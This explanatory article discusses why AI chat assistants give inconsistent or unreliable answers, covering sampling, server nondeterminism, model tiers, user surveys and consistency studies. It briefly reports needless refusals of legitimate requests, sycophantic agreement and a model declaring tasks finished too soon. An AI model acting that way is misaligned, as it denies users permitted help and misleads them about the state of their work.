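# Why AI Chat Assistants Feel Unreliable and Slow, and How Useful They Are in Practice

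## What is a chat assistant, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

A chat assistant is a general-purpose AI system that a person uses by exchanging written or spoken messages with it. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Copilot from Microsoft. People use them to draft letters, understand a diagnosis, fix a spreadsheet or plan a holiday. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

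Many people who try a chat assistant come away annoyed because its answers change, some are confidently false, and a usable result can take several attempts. Some users conclude that the tools are useless. Defenders reply that the critics tried an old or free model, or gave it an unsuitable job. Judging between them requires knowing what is behind the chat window and which failing a person means by "unreliable".

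### How a reply comes about

Every chat assistant is built on a language model, a trained network that produces text from the text it receives, one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average.

When a user sends a message, the app also sends the model the earlier turns of the conversation, instructions that the company wrote and the user normally never sees, and often uploaded files or notes from past chats. The model's context is all the text it can take into account for its next reply. Two people who type the same sentence may therefore give the model quite different contexts. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI began to show ChatGPT's users which past chats and files went into a reply. Contexts can be very long. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists the most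 input that developers can send to that OpenAI model as 922,000 tokens, which is roughly 690,000 words.

The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "Lisbon is the capital of", nearly all the probability falls on "Portugal", while after "For dinner you could try", it is spread over many tokens. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the context and runs the model again. A 400-word reply takes about 530 rounds. The random choice is one reason the same question can get different answers. Early words also affect later ones. If the third line of a travel plan puts a hotel at €110 a night, the model produces the total in the twentieth line from text that includes that figure.

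The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, the developer has the network predict the next token across a vast body of text and adjusts its internal numbers after each prediction to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting network continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. In the second stage, the developer rewards replies that human raters prefer and, for tasks with a checkable answer such as mathematics or code, replies that are correct.

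Training also has a cutoff date. For GPT-6.2 Astra it is 18 May 2026, so the training data doesn't include a restaurant's closing that August. Developers have added two things to the basic procedure that help with such gaps and with harder questions.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate working, often hidden from the user, before it answers. It still produces text one token at a time, but the working becomes part of its context, so it can add up the costs of a trip, find that they exceed the budget and change the hotel before it answers. This takes longer than answering directly. In ChatGPT, paying users set how much the model reasons with a slider. In Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning is always on (TrustList, *Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026).

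The other is tools. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a calculation, then ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context. Search gives the model access to this week's prices, but if the model relies on a bad page, its reply will be bad too. Even ChatGPT's free plan includes web search, file uploads and data analysis, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. An agent uses tools to take actions over many steps instead of only replying in a conversation.

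### The model and the product

The strongest generally available models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. A person who says "I tried ChatGPT" may well have never used any of them. ChatGPT is a product, and the model behind it depends on what the user pays, which settings they choose and how much they have used it that week.

At the end of October 2026, the model a ChatGPT user got depended on their plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan got GPT-5.6 Luna, and could press a "Think" button to have it reason more about harder questions. Subscribers to Plus, the next plan up, got GPT-6 Sol. Only the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans offered the stronger GPT-6 Astra in ordinary chats. Schock (2026), in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*, reported that in late November OpenAI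 gave the paid plans other than Go a conversational version of GPT-6.2 Sol, while free and Go users kept the models they had.

ChatGPT's free users get Luna, the smallest model of its family. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* said the August change that introduced Luna restricted free users to OpenAI's weakest model. OpenAI objected that Luna was still better than the model it replaced. The Decoder accepted that but maintained that free users have no access to the company's frontier reasoning models. Both claims are true, so a free user in late 2026 had a better assistant than a year earlier, but a much weaker one than the assistant that made headlines.

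A new GPT model may not reach ChatGPT's regular chats at launch. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, free users' regular chats still ran on an older default, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT in September, but at first only in Work, the part of the product meant for whole projects. This confusing arrangement prompted TechRadar's *GPT-6 just exposed something confusing about ChatGPT*.

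The model behind a chat assistant can change even when the user changes nothing. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, free users could send ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025). An automatic router also sent some questions to a reasoning model and the rest to a faster one. OpenAI later stopped this routing for free and Go users, according to Somatirtha's *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model*. In August 2026, it gave paying users one model for both quick and slow replies, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). ChatGPT still automatically moves subscribers on the $200 Pro plan to an older model when they use up their weekly allowance of the top one.

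The same name can also cover different models or behavior. In February 2026, OpenAI changed the tone and style of GPT-5.2 Instant but kept the name (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026). In October, some Plus and Pro subscribers could have a different default model in ChatGPT Work from other subscribers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

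Anthropic's plans differ in a similar way. In July 2026, its Max and Team Premium plans included Claude Fable 5, while Pro and Team Standard subscribers needed usage credits to run it (Sood, 2026, *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*). Conversely, Anthropic also sells one model as two products. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved, so Fable could refuse a biologist's question that Mythos would answer.

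So a bad experience with "ChatGPT" is evidence about one model, at one setting, in one month. But someone who complains about the free version is still describing the product OpenAI gave them, so defenders can't rebut a complaint about Luna by citing a benchmark score for Astra.

### Four things people mean by "reliable"

Suppose someone asks an assistant to plan three nights in Lisbon for two people in March, for at most €600, not counting flights. The assistant proposes a hotel at €110 a night, €180 for food and €75 for trams and tickets, for a total of €585. "Is this reply reliable?" can mean at least four things.

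Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. If the hotel actually charges €140 in March, the plan costs €675 and breaks the budget, even though the assistant added correctly and appeared to follow the instructions. Longer replies are more likely to contain an error because they make more claims. Suppose the plan contains 30 factual statements, each with an independent 98% chance of being true. The chance that all 30 are true is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. The assistant is then 98% accurate per statement, but almost half its plans contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster, so more plans are free of errors than this calculation implies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* likewise notes that the company's measured error rates are much lower per claim than per response, because most responses contain several claims.

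Consistency is how often an assistant gives the same answer in substance to the same request, whether the answer is right or wrong. If a user asks for the Lisbon plan again, the assistant may suggest a different hotel, which is harmless because there are many good plans. But if it says in one reply that a museum is open on Monday and in the next that it is closed, one of the replies must be false. Agreement between replies proves much less about whether they are correct, because an assistant can be perfectly consistent while wrongly saying the museum is open all ten times it is asked.

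Calibration is how well the confidence an assistant expresses matches how often it is right. If it marks a hundred statements as 90% certain, about ninety should be true. Most replies give no percentages, so the user has to judge confidence from the wording. The Lisbon plan is poorly calibrated if it states a guessed hotel price as confidently as the name of the river. A well-calibrated plan would mark the price as an estimate to confirm. Calibration alone isn't enough. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of methods, separates it from discrimination, which is how well the expressed confidence distinguishes successes from failures. An assistant that attaches "70% sure" to everything and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the traveller decide which statements to look up.

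The last sense of reliability is doing what was asked. A plan can be accurate, sensibly hedged and the same every time, but still go over budget at €850 because it includes a restaurant "worth the splurge", or cover one traveller instead of two. Users tend to call this unreliability too, but giving the assistant better knowledge of Lisbon would not fix it.

Engineers define reliability somewhat differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which draws on practice in safety-critical fields such as nuclear power, splits it into consistency, robustness (what happens when conditions change, such as when the user rephrases a request), predictability (which includes calibration) and safety (how bad the failures are). The paper deliberately leaves out average accuracy, which it treats as a matter of capability. It argues that greater capability does not automatically bring greater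 reliability, so each needs its own tests. For ordinary users, reliability has to include accuracy, since a wrong hotel price is the first thing they would complain about, but the paper is right to warn against inferring reliability from a capability score.

The launch of GPT-6.2 in November 2026 supports this point. The models did very well on benchmarks, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops, tasks declared finished too soon and confusing replies. OpenAI said some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that the experience could be better. Its own tests of the version for ordinary chats, which Schock summarises, were also mixed. The new model made far fewer false statements than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had earlier reported factual errors. Its error rate was about the same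 on other factual questions and on hard medical, legal and financial ones. It followed instructions more reliably, but it refused legitimate requests slightly more often and stuck more firmly to OpenAI's default behaviour when users were entitled to change it. Whether it is more reliable than its predecessor therefore depends on what the user needs from it.

### What "useful" means

An unreliable tool may still be worth having, as anyone who uses a weather forecast knows. Usefulness here means what a person gets done with the tool compared with the best alternative open to them, with the cost of checking included. Where the finished work is equally good either way, this comes down to time:

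time saved = time by the best other method − (time to ask + time to wait + time to check + time to repair)

In the Lisbon example, using invented figures, a first-time visitor would need two hours to plan the trip with a guidebook and a search engine. With the assistant, they spend 5 minutes writing the request, 2 waiting, 25 checking prices and opening hours, and 15 replacing what turned out to be wrong. The total is 47 minutes, which saves them 73. A friend who used to live in Lisbon could plan the trip alone in 30 minutes. With the assistant, the friend needs only 10 minutes for checking, but the total is still 32 minutes, two more than planning alone. The visitor could therefore be right to call the assistant a great help and the friend right to call it pointless, even though both received the same reply with the same errors.

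Whether an assistant is reliable enough for a task often depends on how much time and attention a person needs to check its output. Adding up a trip budget takes a minute, so a mistake there does little harm. Finding out whether a hotel's street is quiet at night may take longer than choosing a hotel from scratch, in which case the assistant's opinion about the street is of very little use even if it is usually correct. Good calibration reduces this work because it lets the user check only the doubtful statements.

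Any check will miss some errors, so their expected harm should also be counted, which is the chance of missing an error multiplied by the damage it does. A wrong closing time wastes an afternoon, but a wrong statement about visa rules can ruin the whole trip, so a single average error rate is a poor guide to how much checking a reply needs. The gains also include more than saved time. A traveller who spends the full two hours with the assistant may come out with a better plan, and another may make a plan who otherwise wouldn't have made one at all.

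## What do users complain about, and how common are the complaints?

The fullest tally of complaints about chat assistants comes from a small survey of people who use them a great deal. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through Reddit forums about AI and productivity. About half of the respondents who gave an occupation were software developers or students, and four in five used an assistant daily or almost daily. The researchers asked for the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models, let people answer in their own words and sorted the 170 answers into themes. These were the ten most common:

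| Complaint | Mentions | Share of 170 answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 38 | 22.4% | Invented facts and citations |
| Content filtering | 26 | 15.3% | Needless refusals, blocked creative writing |
| Lost context | 17 | 10.0% | Forgetting earlier instructions |
| Usage limits | 15 | 8.8% | Caps on free messages |
| Slow responses | 14 | 8.2% | Delays even on paid plans |
| Ignored instructions | 13 | 7.6% | Wrong format |
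| Wordiness | 13 | 7.6% | Long preambles, too many lists |
| Repetition | 10 | 5.9% | Loops, recycled text |
| Poor reasoning | 8 | 4.7% | Errors in arithmetic or logic |
| Sycophancy | 5 | 2.9% | Agreeing with users instead of correcting them |

Hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact, is the most common complaint, but fewer than a quarter of the answers mention it. Users mentioned forgotten instructions, ignored instructions and wordiness a combined 43 times, so failing to do what they asked seems to annoy them about as much as getting facts wrong. Nobody complained that the assistant gives different replies to the same question, probably in part because people seldom ask the same question twice. The counts are rough because the researchers sorted the answers themselves, without an independent check.

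Awan and colleagues are only partly right that reducing one of the top two complaints would increase the other. They argue that tighter filters would reduce hallucination but produce more refusals, and an assistant that declines to guess at a citation does refuse more often. But the examples under content filtering are mostly of another kind, and a company can let its assistant write a violent short story without letting it invent a court case.

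The same people were fairly satisfied overall. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave Claude an average of 3.80, ChatGPT and DeepSeek 3.78 each, and Gemini 3.51. Meta's Llama came last with 2.95, though only 21 people rated it. About 19% of ChatGPT's users were dissatisfied with it, judging by the published scores. The share is probably higher among everyone who has tried ChatGPT, because people rated only the assistants they had actively used in the past six months, so the figure leaves out those who had already given up on it.

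Of the 170 users with complete data, 82.4% used two or more assistants. The researchers take this as a sign that switching is easy and that people pick different tools for different tasks. It can also be a sign of discontent, since Claude users who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude.

ChatGPT's paying users rated it 3.87 and its free users 3.72, a difference too small to be statistically significant. This comparison bears on the defence that critics have only tried the free version. The researchers conclude that satisfaction depends on the basic model and not on the paid extras, but 69 people in each group are too few to establish that. Given how widely the ratings varied, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 in favour of the free version to 0.5 in favour of the paid one. People who pay have also usually decided already that they like the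 product, which may raise their ratings.

### Why the percentages differ so much

Programmers appear to report trouble far more often. The 2025 annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, covered more than 49,000 of them. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66% reported AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI-written code took more time. More of them distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%). A year earlier, 43% had trusted it, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Stack Overflow's own analysis shows trust falling from 40% to 29%, so the exact level is uncertain, but both sets of figures show a decline.

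The 66% and the 22% for hallucination come from different questions, so they don't show that programmers have three times as much trouble. According to the wording in Tech.co's *Survey*, Stack Overflow asked which of a list of problems people had encountered when using AI tools. Someone who had met one nearly right answer all year could tick that box, along with several others. Awan and colleagues asked for the single most frustrating limitation and offered no list, so someone who met hallucinations every day but hated message caps more might mention only the caps. Neither number is an error rate, so both could stay almost the same even if an assistant halved its errors.

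Stack Overflow's respondents are also volunteers. The company recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The term "AI tools" covers more than chat assistants, and in 2026 Stack Overflow began to ask about AI tools and AI agents together, which makes it even harder to isolate what programmers think of chat assistants.

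Some complaints may also be about older models. More than half of the ChatGPT users surveyed by Awan and colleagues had used it for over 18 months, so their most frustrating experience could date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers asked which plan people had, but not which model had frustrated them. Many users couldn't have answered anyway, because ChatGPT's default model changes so often. Complaints from 2025 are therefore good evidence of what bothers people, but not of how often the assistants of December 2026 go wrong.

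### How much people use AI

People complain about these tools but still use them widely, and ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports that 75% of US adults have used generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and that 30% use it every day. The publisher, a trade association for technology companies, has an interest in showing that its members' products are popular.

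The polling firm Gallup has no such stake and has tracked use at work for longer. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 45% a year earlier, and 16% said they used it daily, up from 10% (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026; Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Daily use therefore grew by more than half in a year, but about five in six employees still don't use AI every day. The 53% also includes people who use AI for only a few tasks a year.

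Surveys that use a different threshold for counting someone as a user get different results. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults online between June and August 2026, including 20,275 workers. It counted workers as users if they used AI for work at least once a month, and 45% did. The sample wasn't random, but the survey weighted the answers to match the population.

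The share of working hours spent using AI is more informative than the share of workers who use it. In May 2026, US workers spent 6.3% of all working hours using generative AI, according to a nationally representative survey described in Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026). In the same survey, 45.2% of employed adults used it for work. If users work about as many hours as other people, they spend roughly 14% of their working time with it (6.3 divided by 45.2), or about five and a half hours of a 40-hour week. This average probably combines a small group who use AI all day and a large group who use it now and then.

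All these figures cover AI in general. In Gallup's 2025 poll, just over 60% of employees who used AI at work used chatbots, so the share of employees who use a chat assistant at work is smaller than the share who use any AI.

### People who stay away or give up

The most detailed list of reasons for not using chat assistants comes from a company with something to sell. F-Secure makes security software, and in April 2026 it surveyed 1,500 consumers in the US and the UK, partly to find out whether a security guarantee would win over people who don't use chatbots. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), 280 non-users could choose several reasons:

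| Reason for not using AI chatbots | Share of 280 non-users |
|---|---|
| Don't trust them | 42.9% |
| Don't see the need | 42.5% |
| Effect on jobs and society | 25.0% |
| Wrong information | 23.6% |
| Don't know how to use them | 18.2% |
| Scams | 16.1% |
| Stored conversations | 11.8% |
| Haven't got around to it | 9.6% |
| Have heard negative things | 9.3% |

Distrust and lack of need are about equally common reasons, and they overlap less than one might expect. Of the people who gave at least one of them, 73 named distrust but not lack of need, 72 named lack of need but not distrust, and 47 named both. Even with a security guarantee, 70% of the first group would still stay away, compared with 51% of the second. The groups are small, and F-Secure estimates that the true gap is between 3 and 34 percentage points.

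Distrust here includes more than a fear of wrong answers, which fewer than a quarter of non-users named. People can also distrust a chatbot because of what the company does with their data, or because they once got stuck in an airline's automated help line. F-Secure defined a chatbot as any program that simulates conversation, and one respondent it quotes complains of getting stuck in a loop with a customer-service bot. Better factual accuracy would not reduce the distrust many of these people feel.

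Saying you "don't see the need" for an assistant is also a weaker claim than saying it's useless. A retired person who has no letters to write and enjoys planning their own holidays may not need an assistant or have an opinion about its quality. None of the nine reasons is "I tried it and it didn't help", so we can't use the list to tell people who never tried an assistant from people who gave up on one.

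Lazer and colleagues found that 10% of workers had tried AI only once or twice, while 45% used it for work at least monthly. Some of that 10% must have been disappointed and given up, but others may have only just started, or have jobs with little for an assistant to do. In information and technology, 74% of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% in hospitality and service, so hospitality workers who find AI no help at work are probably right.

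Only a minority of people whose workplaces have AI say it has hurt their work, but it is common to find that it makes little difference. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that, in organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees said it had improved their productivity and fewer than one in ten said it had a negative impact on their work. That leaves at least a quarter who reported neither. Similarly, 45% of the workers in the survey by Lazer and colleagues used AI at least monthly, but only 33% also said it saved them an hour a week, so about a quarter of regular users didn't report saving that much. These are people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong about AI's actual effects, but they show clearly enough how common each opinion is.

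Among workers who used AI at least monthly, 51% told Lazer and colleagues that it was making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 10% of other workers. Both groups could be right about their own line of work, because they do different work, and *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) found that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs to begin with. It may also be that the other workers don't know what they are missing, or that regular users are justifying a habit.

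### Why people keep using tools they distrust

There is nothing contradictory in using an assistant every day and trusting none of its answers. Suppose a programmer needs ten minutes to write a short piece of code. Asking an assistant and testing its version takes three minutes, and if the test fails, the programmer throws the code away and writes it by hand. If the assistant's code works with probability *p*, the average time is

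3 + (1 − *p*) × 10 minutes

which is less than ten whenever *p* is above 0.3. An assistant that fails half the time would still save two minutes per attempt, as long as the test catches every failure. If asking and testing took nine minutes, the code would have to work more than 90% of the time to be worth the trouble. Low trust is therefore compatible with heavy use wherever checking is cheap. Writing and editing often fit this description, because the user can read a draft and see whether they like it. They were the most common use in a mid-2026 poll by Gallup, at 51% of AI users, just ahead of search and research at 49%, where checking usually costs more.

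But many people who say they have doubts don't check. In F-Secure's survey, 80.9% of users felt uncertain at some point, and 89.5% said checking was fully or mostly their responsibility. Only 29.9% checked answers regularly, while 35.5% rarely or never did. Almost half said they don't question a response further if it sounds right. F-Secure sells protection, so it has an interest in making users look careless. But people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness in a survey, so if anything, the true rate of checking is probably lower.

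Some people also have little choice about using AI. Ijaz reports in *Stack Overflow Survey Reveals Developers Still Use AI Tools Despite Frustrations* that programmers gave pressure from managers, as well as practical benefits, as reasons for using tools that frustrate them. Lazer and colleagues found that where almost everyone at a workplace used AI, 66% of workers said their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. Workplaces that were already demanding may have adopted AI faster, but employees there still can't easily stop using it.

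In the survey by Awan and colleagues, people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while people who had started with a competitor rated it 2.82. That gap is far larger than the gap between any two of the leading assistants, which suggests that people's ratings depend a great deal on what they are used to.

Continued use is still evidence of some benefit. People choose to ask ChatGPT for things like recipes and can easily stop, so it is very hard to believe that the tool is useless to all of its weekly users. But continued use doesn't show that a typical user benefits overall, because errors that users never notice can't discourage them from coming back. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* makes the related point that obvious fabrications are easy to catch, while false but plausible citations and errors in mostly correct summaries go unnoticed.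 As assistants improve, the remaining errors may become harder to spot, and complaints could then fall faster than the harm does.

Users also rarely complain in the conversations themselves. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% included any feedback from the user, and that feedback was often no more specific than "wrong". Some of the other conversations surely went well, but in others the user may have given up without saying so.

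## Why does the same question get different answers?

A chat assistant asked the same question twice rarely gives the same reply word for word, and sometimes the second reply contradicts the first. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software is designed to pick tokens at random. The rest comes from how companies run their servers, how users word their questions, what else is in the context and which model answers.

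### Sampling

Temperature, a setting that controls how likely the software is to choose less probable tokens, partly determines how much sampling makes replies differ. At 1, the software samples from the model's probabilities as they are. At 0, it always chooses the most probable token, which effectively turns sampling off. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) reports that the default is 1 for developers who use OpenAI's and Google's models, and that most public chat apps also use 1.

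Suppose an assistant answers 97% of the time that a Lisbon museum is closed on Mondays, and 3% of the time that it is open. The chance of getting "closed" ten times in a row is 0.97 to the power of 10, or about 74%, so about one in four people who ask ten times will see a contradiction. Someone who asks twice will see one about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). A study that counts how many questions get ten identical answers can therefore make an assistant look much less consistent than most users would find it.

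### Shared servers

The same question can still get different replies when developers set the temperature to 0, which should make the reply identical every time. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model needs an enormous number of additions for every token.

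The order of those additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides each sum among the chip's processing units. The same question may therefore produce very slightly different token probabilities at quiet and busy hours. The difference usually has no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text.

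"Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" showed that repeating the same large multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. This contradicts many engineers' explanation that answers vary because the units of a chip work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. A server would also give the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user's reply can change because other people's requests do.

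Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the temperature at 0. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so the difference at that point was harmless.

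When the lab made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. But this fix slowed the server. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, later brought the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. They still recommend the feature mainly for debugging and for research that must be reproducible. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, proposes doing the extra work only for requests that need repeatable replies.

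These rounding differences affect reasoning models more because they write so much text before they answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models with sampling off on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, and the length of its replies typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. For the two models that don't reason, accuracy varied by less than 2 points. Nine points is fewer than three of the 30 problems, and models this small may behave differently from those behind ChatGPT. Storing numbers with more digits removed almost all of the variation but doubled the time and memory needed.

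Shared servers probably add little to the variation that users notice in an ordinary chat, where sampling is already on. When Yuan and colleagues turned sampling on and averaged 64 attempts at each problem, accuracy varied by less than one point between set-ups. A busy server may therefore change which reply a user gets, but it hardly changes the average quality of replies. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that rounding noticeably shifts a token's probability only when that probability is between about 0.1 and 0.9. Rounding can therefore affect the token after "For dinner you could try" much more than the one after "Lisbon is the capital of".

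### How often the substance changes

A change in an answer's wording matters much less than a change in the answer itself. The best-known test for changed answers is *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), which took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals. It asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each hypothesis was true or false, and compared the answers with the published findings. GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in mid-2024, and GPT-5 mini 80% of the time a year later.

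In 2025, ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers for 13.2% of the hypotheses when asked about each one ten times, down from 19.8% the year before. For the rest, it gave the same answer all ten times, and that answer was right for 72.9% of all the hypotheses and wrong for 13.9%.

Accuracy is the bigger problem. When the published study had not supported a hypothesis, GPT-5 mini was right only 16.4% of the time, because it nearly always answered "true". For it to score 80% overall, at most 24% of the hypotheses can have been unsupported, even if it was right about all the others. Answering "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%, so the 80% means little. Cicek and colleagues adjust for chance by assuming that a guesser would get half the answers right, which makes the model look better than it was.

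The test was also unusually hard, because the right answers depended on experimental results that even experts can't reliably predict. Both models were weak even for their time, because GPT-3.5 was already old in 2024 and GPT-5 mini was the small version of its family.

Stronger models did better on questions that ordinary people ask. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 270 requests for advice on digital security and privacy from real conversations and put each one to five models ten times. The models ran at their default settings, which included reasoning and web search for the three commercial models. Three AI models then scored the replies against checklists that the researchers had reviewed.

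| Model | Average quality (1 to 10) | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.52 | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.71 | 97.4% |

The worst model was the most consistent. A question counted as consistent if, on average, the key passages of its ten replies supported each other more than not. GPT-5.5's 97% is therefore the share of questions that passed this test, not how often any two replies agree, and a question that passed could still have had a reply that didn't fit the others.

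Some of the differences were real contradictions. When asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection most websites use, makes a site safe, Claude Opus 4.7 once replied that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check of the site's domain. Another time it replied that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both replies scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt either one.

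Answers to health questions were similarly stable. Dalla Pria and colleagues put 15 questions about bird flu to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 30 times each, and found average similarities in meaning between 0.93 and 0.97. Two texts with nothing in common would score about 0.5 on their scale, so these scores are less impressive than they look. Their method also compares the overall meaning of two replies, so it can miss a single contradictory sentence. Kim and colleagues tried methods of this type and found that a direct test for contradiction matched their own judgment better.

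Answers vary much more when a question has many acceptable answers. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight leading models 100 customer comments and asked for lists such as the top five reasons customers had written in. They repeated each request ten times and measured the share of themes on one list that had no match on another. The score was 0.62 for Claude Fable 5, 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A score of 0.6 means that two lists of five share only two themes, so even Fable 5, the steadiest eligible model, replaced about three themes in five. The scores depend heavily on how similar two names must be to count as the same theme. In another set of runs, Fable 5's score ranged from 0.36 under a loose rule to 0.81 under a strict one.

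Experts would also group 100 comments differently, so much of this variation isn't error. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 repeatedly answered questions about two research papers, and 92.3% of its 480 responses were stable. On several of the questions where its answers varied, it alternated between the answer most experts gave and the answer of the one expert who disagreed.

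On difficult problems with a definite solution, consistency differs a lot even between models of the same generation. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 in all three runs, so whether it solved the other eight depended on the run. An overall score can hide this variation, because a model can get different questions wrong each time and still score the same. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), the models' scores on questions modelled on a project-management certificate never moved by more than 1.6 percentage points between runs, but that alone doesn't show that they got the same questions wrong each time.

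### Wording, context and the choice of model

Rewording a question gives the model a different context, which can change the answer even when the meaning is the same. Older models were extremely sensitive to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst wording for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model.

Newer models are steadier, but small changes to a question can still affect their answers. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The most damaging kind of small error, such as a typo or a misplaced space, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Rephrasing the question lowered their scores by at most 0.4 and 5.7 points. These are worst-case figures, not the effect of a typical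 typo. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and another AI model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made them unusually clear. Still, typing errors seem able to reduce accuracy more than an unusual choice of words.

When users reword a question, they often change what it implies without noticing. "Is this neighbourhood safe at night?" and "How dangerous is this neighbourhood at night?" can lead to different answers, and a person would probably answer them differently too. A model that tends to confirm whatever it reads, as GPT-5 mini did with the 719 hypotheses, may even agree with a claim in one chat and with its opposite in another.

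The rest of the context also matters, including notes from past chats and web search results, which can change from day to day. Asking again in the same chat changes the context too, because it now includes the first answer. The model may stick to that answer, or drop it merely because the user objected. Replies can also get worse as a conversation grows long. Most of the tests above sent each question separately, with no memory or earlier messages, so they probably understate how much answers differ between real users.

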